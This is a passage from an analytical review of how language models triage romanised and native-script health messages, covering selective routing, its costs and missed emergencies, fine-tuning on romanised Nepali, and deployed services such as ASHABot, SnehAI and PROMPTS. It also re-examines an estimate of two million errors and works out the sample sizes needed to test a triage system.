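The improvement in F1 also needs a control experiment to show how much of it comes from converting the text. Annotators considered only 2.4% of the messages too vague to judge, yet GPT-4o sent 24% to the second pass. At least nine in ten of those had the wrong label, so almost any second prompt that discouraged the label Insufficient Information might have helped. Routing also improved F1 on native-script messages, by 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Qwen3-80B, compared with 6.6 and 5.9 on romanised ones. Some of the benefit is therefore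 not specific to romanised text. The control could repeat the test with a second pass that reasons about the original text without converting it.

For Qwen3-80B, routing left a 4.3-point gap between scripts. It improved F1 less than applying script-aware prompting to every message did, both in Kannada (69.7 against 75.2) and in Marathi (69.1 against 75.7). A likely reason is that the model often gives a definite label to a message it has misread, and routing then accepts that label.

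### The emergencies that routing misses

Suppose a service receives 1,000 romanised messages, of which 200 are emergencies and 800 are Non-Emergency. At the average error rates of the four leading models, the first pass would sort them roughly as follows.

| First label | True emergencies | Other messages | What routing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 131 | 59 | Accepts the label |
| Non-Emergency | 31 | 539 | Accepts the label |
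| Insufficient Information | 39 | 202 | Sends the message to a second pass |

Khullar and colleagues justify accepting the first two labels by their high precision. Here about 95% of the Non-Emergency labels are correct, but the incorrect 5% include 31 of the 200 emergencies. Because routing does not send these 31 to the second pass, even a perfect second pass would leave emergency recall at about 85%.

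The second pass raised GPT-4o's recall by 5 points, or 10 of the 200 emergencies. If the model's first pass was similar to the four-model average, the second recovered only about a quarter of the 39 emergencies it reprocessed.

The others either kept the label Insufficient Information or became Non-Emergency. A change to Non-Emergency is worse than no change, because it dismisses a case that the first pass left open. Khullar and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and a service should count these cases before adopting the method. A cautious rule would let the second pass promote a message to Emergency but send any proposed Non-Emergency label to a person if the message mentions a symptom.

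The researchers call their method uncertainty-based, but the only sign of uncertainty it uses is the label Insufficient Information. A model that is almost equally likely to output Emergency or Non-Emergency can output Non-Emergency without triggering a second pass. Checking for disagreement between two models, or between repeated runs of one model, would catch some of these cases but would require extra model calls for every message.

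### What the second pass costs

Khullar and colleagues write that routing reduces output tokens by 76% for GPT-4o and 85% for Qwen3-80B, compared with script-aware prompting for every message. Their cost table implies much smaller reductions. GPT-4o's output falls from 329,000 tokens to 249,000, or 24%, and Qwen3-80B's from 668,000 to 319,000, or 52%.

The larger percentages are close to the share of messages that skip the second pass, which is 76% for GPT-4o and 84% for Qwen3-80B. The text may mistakenly give this share as the share of tokens saved. The two differ because every message still uses tokens in the first pass, where the model writes a label and a short explanation.

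A service that already uses ordinary classification would pay more if it added routing. If routed messages need about as much output as the average message under script-aware prompting, the second pass accounts for about 79,000 of GPT-4o's 249,000 output tokens and the first pass for the other 170,000. Routing would then produce about one and a half times as much output as ordinary classification. The same calculation gives a similar ratio for Qwen3-80B. Input costs also rise, because the service must send the triage instructions again with each routed message.

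That is still a modest price for catching more emergencies, as long as the service budgets for an increase rather than a saving.

### Training on romanised text

Training a model on romanised text could make conversion unnecessary and help the model reply in the form its users type. The Nepali study cites a sexual and reproductive health chatbot whose users wrote 61.0% of their queries in romanised Nepali, 23.2% in Devanagari and 15.8% in English.

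Rimal and Rimal fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 9,000 instructions and answers, adjusting about 1% of each model's parameters. Before training, none of the models answered in romanised Nepali. Given ten test questions, Llama-3.1-8B left six unanswered, Mistral-7B left five blank, and Qwen3-8B replied in English or Devanagari. After training, all three answered every question in romanised Nepali, and their chrF++ scores rose from 5–13 to 24–27.

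The other study, *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, found a similar improvement in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. After training, their scores rose from 10–14 to 29–31, and the share of outputs that looked like English fell from 54–92% to almost zero.

These gains overstate how much the models learned about Nepali, because part of the improvement came from learning which language to answer in. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and the prompts didn't ask for an answer in romanised Nepali.

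The starting prompt also affected which model appeared to learn most. Llama-3.1-8B gained 21.3 points and Qwen2.5-3B gained 17.0 over their starting scores with one prompt. With another starting prompt, the gains were 17.8 and 19.2, although the fine-tuned scores were the same. This weakens Rimal and Rimal's theory that a model with a poor starting score has more room to adapt and is therefore a better choice for repeated training.

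The newer study also trained each model three times with different random seeds. Scores typically varied by 0.6 to 1.0 points between runs, so the half-point difference between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in Rimal and Rimal's single runs is weak evidence of which is better.

Token counts are not a reliable guide to the best model either. Rimal and Rimal blamed some of Llama's difficulties on a tokeniser that breaks romanised Nepali into too many pieces. But the later researchers found that Llama's tokeniser used 2.94 tokens per word, fewer than Qwen's 3.00 or Mistral's 3.30. Gemma-2-2B used the fewest, 2.72, and had the worst scores of the three small models.

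The choice of spelling is a bigger problem for a health service. The newer study gives every word one spelling. Like the formal schemes for Hindi, it writes out vowels that people often omit, so घर ("house") becomes *ghara* instead of *ghar*. About 36% of the words in its public sample end in such a vowel. Rimal and Rimal allowed some variation, but software still produced their spellings. Neither study measured classification or tested messages that people had typed.

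Jawad and colleagues tested classification after fine-tuning on romanised Bangla, but their scores are too regular to rely on. Husain and colleagues got more convincing results with Llama 2 on romanised text, though they also used software-generated spelling.

Work on search and classification has had mixed results. Gharami and colleagues describe a study in which training a search system on both native-script and romanised queries greatly improved its results. Jawad and colleagues cite another in which fine-tuned neural models barely outperformed a simple method based on word frequencies when classifying transliterated Bangla, Hindi and Arabic. A simple classifier trained on real triage messages might therefore be a useful comparison before anyone pays to adapt a large model.

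The best training data would be labelled patient messages in their original spelling. The WhatsApp collection has 1,774 such romanised messages, but some languages have too few emergencies to both train a model and test it properly. Nepali has about 41, so setting aside a quarter would provide only about ten for testing.

### Asking the sender a question

Some messages are unclear no matter how well the model handles their spelling. Converting *Main ek BP patient hoon* ("I am a BP patient") to Devanagari doesn't reveal the woman's blood pressure or whether she has a headache, because only she can provide that information.

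Khullar and colleagues didn't test clarifying questions, but their error rates suggest where questions would help. If a service sent a question whenever the model's first pass labelled a message Insufficient Information, it would send about 241 questions for the 1,000 romanised messages in the example above, including 39 to people with emergencies. If more than about a quarter of those 39 people answered promptly, and the model labelled their answers correctly, the questions would catch more emergencies than GPT-4o's second pass appears to.

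The other 202 questions would go to people who had mostly asked something clear and routine, such as what to eat. They would wait longer for an answer, and some might give up. It would be sensible to run the second pass before asking anything, and to ask a question only if the message was still unclear, although a sender with an emergency would wait slightly longer.

The wording of the question matters too. "Please give more details" invites another message that the model may misread. A short list of danger signs, such as bleeding, fever and trouble breathing, with a number to type for each, would avoid irregular spelling in the reply. It would also show the sender which symptoms are urgent. This design seems promising, but researchers would need to measure how many people answer, how quickly they do so and whether they understand the list.

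Asking a question only when the model labels a message Insufficient Information still wouldn't reach the 31 people whose emergencies it labelled Non-Emergency. Asking everyone about danger signs would reach them, but would add a step for the many people with routine questions.

### Having people check the labels

Human annotators agreed about as often on romanised messages as on native-script ones. In the sample they labelled twice, they agreed on all 17 romanised Kannada messages and 13 of 17 romanised Telugu messages. Yet Kannada was the language in which Qwen3-32B's errors most often followed a misreading. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that human review could be especially useful in languages that models read poorly.

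It is hard to decide which messages staff should review. In the same example, checking every message labelled Insufficient Information would mean reading about 241 out of 1,000, and would raise emergency recall to about 85% if the reviewers made no mistakes. Catching the remaining 31 emergencies would mean reading another 570 messages. Since staff must answer the messages labelled Emergency anyway, they would then be reading all 1,000, and the model would only affect the order in which they read them.

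Ordering messages by label is still useful. Staff could read the Emergency messages first, then the unclear ones, then the rest, so that a wrong label would delay a reply rather than prevent one. The harm from the delay would depend on how quickly staff reached the last group.

If a service can't read every message the model labels Non-Emergency, it can check a random sample. At these error rates, a sample of 100 would contain about five emergencies, though by chance it might contain two or ten. A sample of 500 would give a much steadier estimate. Separate samples for each language and script would show where the model misses the most emergencies, so that reviewers could spend more time there.

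## What the errors mean for health services in use

Khullar and colleagues ran all their tests on past messages and deployed nothing, so no patient waited longer because of a wrong label. The effect of such a label would depend on what a service lets software decide and which decisions a person sees, and existing services differ a lot on both.

ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in Rajasthan, India, over WhatsApp. SnehAI, created by the Population Foundation of India, talks to young people about sex and contraception on Facebook Messenger. PROMPTS, run by the nonprofit Jacaranda Health, answers text messages from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya.

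### What people send

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the service with 20 community health workers (ASHAs) and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them. Over 107 days the ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. They sent 1,040 of these by tapping a question the bot had suggested and 470 as voice recordings, and typed only 251 (14%). The sample questions in the paper are all in Devanagari except *Kya aayushman yojna pure bharat me lagu hai*, which asks whether a government health scheme applies across India.

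One ASHA said she preferred voice messages because Hindi is difficult to type, especially the "half letters" used to join consonants. Voice messages avoid spelling problems, but the software that transcribes them makes other mistakes. In a question about a newborn's slow breathing, it transcribed साँस ("breath") as सास ("mother-in-law"). GPT-4, the model behind ASHABot, still answered about breathing. The two words differ only in whether the vowel is nasal, which people often don't mark when they romanise Hindi.

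Users of the SnehAI chatbot write in Hinglish. *An Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Young People’s Sexual and Reproductive Health* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that 135,263 people sent it about 3.1 million messages between May and September 2020. About 52% of these were free text, and most of the rest were menu taps. Men made up 93% of users, so the service offers little evidence about how women describe a problem in pregnancy.

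Messages to PROMPTS mix Swahili with English and contain abbreviations, slang and emojis, according to *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues. Swahili is normally written in Latin letters, so these messages are evidence about code-mixing and untidy spelling, not romanisation. The same is true of messages to MomConnect, a South African government service for mothers. *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages* (2019) analysed 182,000 of them, which included all 11 of the country's official languages at the time.

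### What the software decides

Only PROMPTS performs triage. ASHABot searches a set of documents chosen by doctors and either writes an answer from them or replies that it doesn't know. Its published design has no separate step for judging urgency. One sample question is why a child had jaundice immediately after birth. Under the triage rules in the WhatsApp study, that would be an emergency, but ASHABot handles it the same way as a question about vaccination dates.

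SnehAI first compares each message with a list of patterns written by its developers. A pattern can allow for some spelling variation. For example, one that accepts any number of *a*'s after *kh* would match both *khana* and *khaana*. If nothing matches, a Microsoft language service called LUIS guesses what the user wants. The developers trained it on common Hinglish misspellings, but Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong guess produces an irrelevant reply.

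PROMPTS sorts messages by risk. Zhang and colleagues built a classifier called TRIM-AI that gives each message a probability for each of 58 topics, such as back pain or a baby's breathing. Experts assigned a risk score to each topic, and the system combines the two:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

$p_i$ is the probability of topic $i$ and $r_i$ is its risk score. In an invented example, a message has a 70% chance of being about diet, with a risk of 1, and a 30% chance of being about bleeding, with a risk of 10, so its overall score is 3.7. A system that chose only the most likely topic would treat the message as a diet question, but this method moves it up the queue because it might be about bleeding. This is a better use of uncertainty than selective routing, which accepts a Non-Emergency label even when it is only slightly more probable than the alternative. The method can still fail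 when the model gives a danger a low probability. If the chance of bleeding were only 10%, the score would be 1.9, below that of a mild complaint with a risk of 3.

TRIM-AI was also trained on the service's own messages. Helpdesk staff had labelled 107,714 of them, and training on another 939,819 unlabelled messages adapted the model to how users write. Jacaranda's earlier system had translated every message into English with Google Translate, which Zhang and colleagues considered a poor way to handle mixed text. TRIM-AI reached a weighted F1 of 77.4%, close to GPT-4o's score on romanised WhatsApp messages, but the tasks differ because TRIM-AI chose among 58 topics and GPT-4o among three labels.

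Jacaranda has used TRIM-AI in the live service since June 2022, though these figures may no longer describe it. The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health*, a funder's profile of the charity, says a customised language model, UlizaMama, now powers the helpdesk.

### Where a person checks

In ASHABot, nurse-midwives see a question only when the bot replies that it doesn't know the answer, which happened with 264 of 1,612 clinical questions. The other 1,348 answers (84%) went straight to the health worker. A mistake stated confidently therefore reached her unchecked, although the trainers had told her to consult her supervisor when in doubt.

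The check was also slow. At least three nurse-midwives had to agree on an answer before the bot passed it on, and they accepted only 1,491 of the 6,915 requests the bot sent them. They agreed on answers to 19 questions, and those answers took 59 hours on average. By then the ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere.

In a triage service, a delay like that would make the label "Insufficient Information" almost as harmful as "Non-Emergency" to someone with an emergency, even with people checking.

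PROMPTS has a much faster check. According to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), software answers about 86% of messages by itself and passes the rest to clinical staff, who work around the clock and answer high-priority messages within a minute. An undated page from the Rockefeller Foundation, another funder, puts the automatic share at about 70%. The two figures may come from different periods.

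According to the foundation's page, the service receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, and about a dozen nurses handle the 30% that software passes on. If that is the whole team, each nurse deals with 250 to 300 messages a day, or about one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. That leaves little spare time, so a rise in false alarms would quickly become a problem.

SnehAI's published design has no such check. It offers two telephone helplines, one for reproductive health and one for gender-based violence, but the user has to choose the helpline option from the menu. About 5% of visits to SnehAI's content were to the helplines.

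### What the services have measured

During testing, two doctors rated the accuracy of ASHABot's answers. The first doctor's 63 ratings averaged 93.65%, and the second's 100 ratings averaged 85%. These averages and the published spreads exactly fit a three-point scale on which the lowest rating counts as 33%, so the averages are probably not the percentages of answers that were correct. If the doctors used that scale, the first gave 6 answers the lowest rating, and the second gave 5 the lowest rating and 35 the middle one.

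If between 5% and 10% of the 1,348 automatic answers were equally poor, health workers received roughly 70 to 130 poor answers. When the bot asked whether an answer was helpful, 95.7% of replies were "yes", but the ASHAs might not have noticed a poor answer, since someone who already knew the right one would have had little reason to ask. Ramjee and colleagues deployed the bot only after these checks and after local officials had approved it. The accuracy scores were not broken down by script, so they don't show how accurately the bot answered romanised questions.

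SnehAI's published figures measure use, not accuracy. Of about 1.6 million free-text messages, the system counted 99,936 as questions on one of six health topics. The figures don't show how many of the rest were small talk and how many were health questions the system failed to recognise.

PROMPTS has the strongest evidence of benefit to patients. In a randomised trial, Vatsa and colleagues recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 Kenyan health facilities and offered the service to women at half of them. Women offered the service scored 0.08 standard deviations higher on knowledge about pregnancy and newborn care, which would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They also made similar small gains in birth preparation, routine care and newborn care. The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, the outcome closest to triage. The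 confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.08 standard deviations, so a small benefit is possible.

The trial compared women who were offered the whole service with women who weren't, so it can't show whether the triage was accurate. Most of the trial took place before TRIM-AI replaced the system based on Google Translate. Jacaranda's director of technology told the Rockefeller Foundation that the current model classifies a question's type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy. This is the operator's own figure, and the page doesn't explain how Jacaranda measured it.

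Jha and colleagues studied a maternal health assistant in India that was not yet in use, though a pilot has since begun. The existing WhatsApp platform serves users in English, Hindi and Assamese and adds 1,500 to 3,000 of them a month. The researchers tested the assistant on 781 past user questions. It answered 17 with a fixed message that either sent the user to emergency care or refused the question as outside its scope. Three experts checked these 17 answers. All four emergency referrals were correct, but one refusal turned away a vague description of pain that could have been a crisis.

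The paper describes this result as having no false negatives. But the experts judged triage only on messages the system had flagged, so they could not have found emergencies among the other 764. A language model scored all 781 replies on how well they flagged emergencies, and the average was 1.12 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. However, a model that misreads informal Hindi could miss the same emergencies as the assistant.

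The test also showed that the system's emergency messages existed only in English, a problem that triage scores would not measure. A Hindi speaker who correctly triggered one might not be able to read it. Jha and colleagues concluded that the service needed versions of these messages in each language.

### Mistakes in ordinary English

Models also mislabel English text, so romanised spelling does not explain every error. Qwen3-32B had a weighted F1 of 74.7 on 397 HealthBench prompts in their original English, a set that excluded the hardest prompts. If that score is treated as the share of correct labels, the model got about a quarter wrong. The four leading models missed about 32% of emergencies in the WhatsApp messages written in English.

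Newer models also gave many wrong answers in the 2026 triage tests described earlier, so a service that closed its script gap would still need protection against wrong labels.

### What a wrong label does to a patient

The table combines the four leading models' average WhatsApp error rates with the designs of these services to show how each mistake would affect patients. It assumes 1,000 messages, of which 200 are emergencies, and compares a fully automatic service with one where nurses read every message except those labelled Non-Emergency.

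| True label and model's label | Native script | Romanised | Fully automatic service | Nurses read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled Non-Emergency | 42 | 31 | Patient gets routine advice and may stay at home | The same, because no nurse sees the message |
| Emergency, labelled Insufficient Information | 24 | 39 | Patient gets a question and loses time answering it | A nurse can send her to a clinic |
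| Non-Emergency, labelled Emergency | 30 | 59 | Patient may make a needless trip | A nurse can correct the mistake |
| Non-Emergency, labelled Insufficient Information | 102 | 202 | Patient gets a question instead of an answer | A nurse answers, which uses her time |

The fully automatic service correctly tells almost as many women to seek urgent care when they write in romanised text (131) as when they write in native script (134). In the service with nurses, more romanised emergencies (170) than native-script ones (157) reach a person, because the models are more likely to call a romanised emergency unclear than to dismiss it.

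This approach would give nurses more to read. They would see about 290 of every 1,000 native-script messages but 430 of every 1,000 romanised ones. For a service receiving 10,000 romanised messages a day, that is 1,400 more than if the messages were in native script. If the nurses couldn't keep up, unclear messages would wait and much of the advantage would be lost.

In a third design, staff read every message and the label only determines the order. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, contrasts this kind of ranking with answering messages in order of arrival in its description of PROMPTS. The difference is easy to estimate if 1,000 messages have built up overnight and staff answer 200 an hour, starting with those labelled Emergency and then the unclear ones.

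| Order of answering | Average wait, all emergencies | Average wait, emergencies labelled Non-Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 2 h 30 min | does not apply |
| By label, all messages in native script | 1 h 6 min | 3 h 14 min |
| By label, all messages romanised | 1 h 9 min | 3 h 35 min |

Romanisation adds only about three minutes to the average wait for emergencies, and triage more than halves that wait in either script. But the average includes women whose emergencies the model misses, and they wait about an hour longer than they would have without triage.

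Checking messages labelled Non-Emergency a second time would help these women most. The assistant that Jha and colleagues tested already includes this check, because the model that writes the reply can still refer a patient to urgent care after the triage step has labelled her message Non-Emergency. This takes little extra processing, since the model has to read the message anyway. It may work less well for romanised text if the same misreading affects both steps.

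### The estimate of two million errors

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra triage errors at their partner organisation alone. They multiply the number of people its programmes have reached by the romanised share of the sample and by an average penalty of 8.6% on romanised messages:

$$41\,000\,000 \times 0.56 \times 0.086 \approx 1\,970\,000$$

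The first number is the weakest because it includes everyone the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014 and rests on the assumption that each person sends one message for a model to triage. Many may never send one, and others may send dozens. The researchers drew their sample from about 133,000 conversations, and at one message per conversation the same calculation gives about 6,400 extra errors.

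The romanised share is uncertain too, because 56% reflects how the researchers balanced their sample. If most of the organisation's users speak Hindi, the true share could be closer to 80%. But Hindi has one of the smallest script gaps, so using the higher share without lowering the penalty would exaggerate the result.

A simple average of the penalty across the six languages gives Nepali as much weight as Hindi, although Hindi has eight times as many romanised messages. This average is 5.8 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for Qwen3-80B. Weighting each language by its number of romanised messages reduces the averages to 5.0 and 9.8.

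The calculation also treats F1 points as if they were percentages of messages. In the 1,000-message example above, romanisation lowers weighted F1 by 9.0 points but the share of correct labels by 13.1 points. F1 falls less because most of the extra errors are messages wrongly labelled Insufficient Information, which only slightly lower the precision of the other two labels. The published estimate is therefore probably too low in this respect.

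| Change to the calculation | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,970,000 |
| GPT-4o's weighted gap, 5.0 points | 1,150,000 |
| Qwen3-80B's weighted gap, 9.8 points | 2,250,000 |
| Fall in correct labels, 13.1 points | 3,010,000 |
| 133,000 conversations instead of 41 million people | 6,400 |

The figure of two million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what would happen if everyone the organisation has ever reached sent one message to a model like these, but it isn't a forecast for the service.

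Most of the two million would be people who asked an ordinary question and were told that it was unclear, so the figure is not a count of missed emergencies. In the same example, romanisation adds about 131 wrong labels per 1,000 messages. Of these, 128 are on messages that were not emergencies, and about three are additional missed emergencies. A wrong label on an ordinary question wastes the person's time and may discourage them from asking again, but this is a different kind of harm from a missed haemorrhage.

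### How large a test needs to be

A service that wants to know whether its own system misses more romanised emergencies needs a lot of them. If emergency recall is 67% in native script, a fall to 62% would mean 50 more missed cases per 1,000 emergencies. The number of true emergencies needed in each script is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

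Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two recalls. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With recalls of 0.67 and 0.62, $n$ is about 1,430. If one message in five is an emergency, people would have to label about 7,150 messages in each script to find that many.

The WhatsApp study was much smaller. Its recall percentages for each language imply about 410 native-script emergencies and 580 romanised ones. With samples of that size, a test of one model would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were about 9 points or more. The average difference of 1.4 points is good news, but a particular model could still have a loss of several points that the study was unlikely to detect.

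Testing each language separately takes even more emergencies, about 17,000 to detect a 5-point fall in each of six languages in two scripts. A service could settle for detecting a 10-point fall, from 67% to 57%, which takes about 370 emergencies per language and script. This would miss moderate falls but catch failures that should stop a launch.

Testing each emergency message in both scripts also reduces the number of messages needed, if native speakers retype the native-script messages in Latin letters. Suppose the model recognises 13% of the emergencies only in native script and 8% only in romanised text. About 660 pairs are then enough to detect the 5-point difference.

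Simulated users are another way to test services that hold a conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests triage chatbots this way, and one of its simulated users writes short, direct messages in a mixture of Swahili and English. Such a test can show whether a chatbot asks a sensible follow-up question, which a set of single messages can't. But a simulated user's spelling may be too regular, so simulation can't replace messages from real users.

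Services with a helpdesk already have a cheaper source of labels, because their staff label messages as part of their normal work. PROMPTS collected more than 100,000 labels this way in less than three years. But if software now answers most messages, staff label only the ones it passes on, which leaves out the emergencies it dismissed. A test set therefore also needs a random sample of the messages that the software answered without staff.
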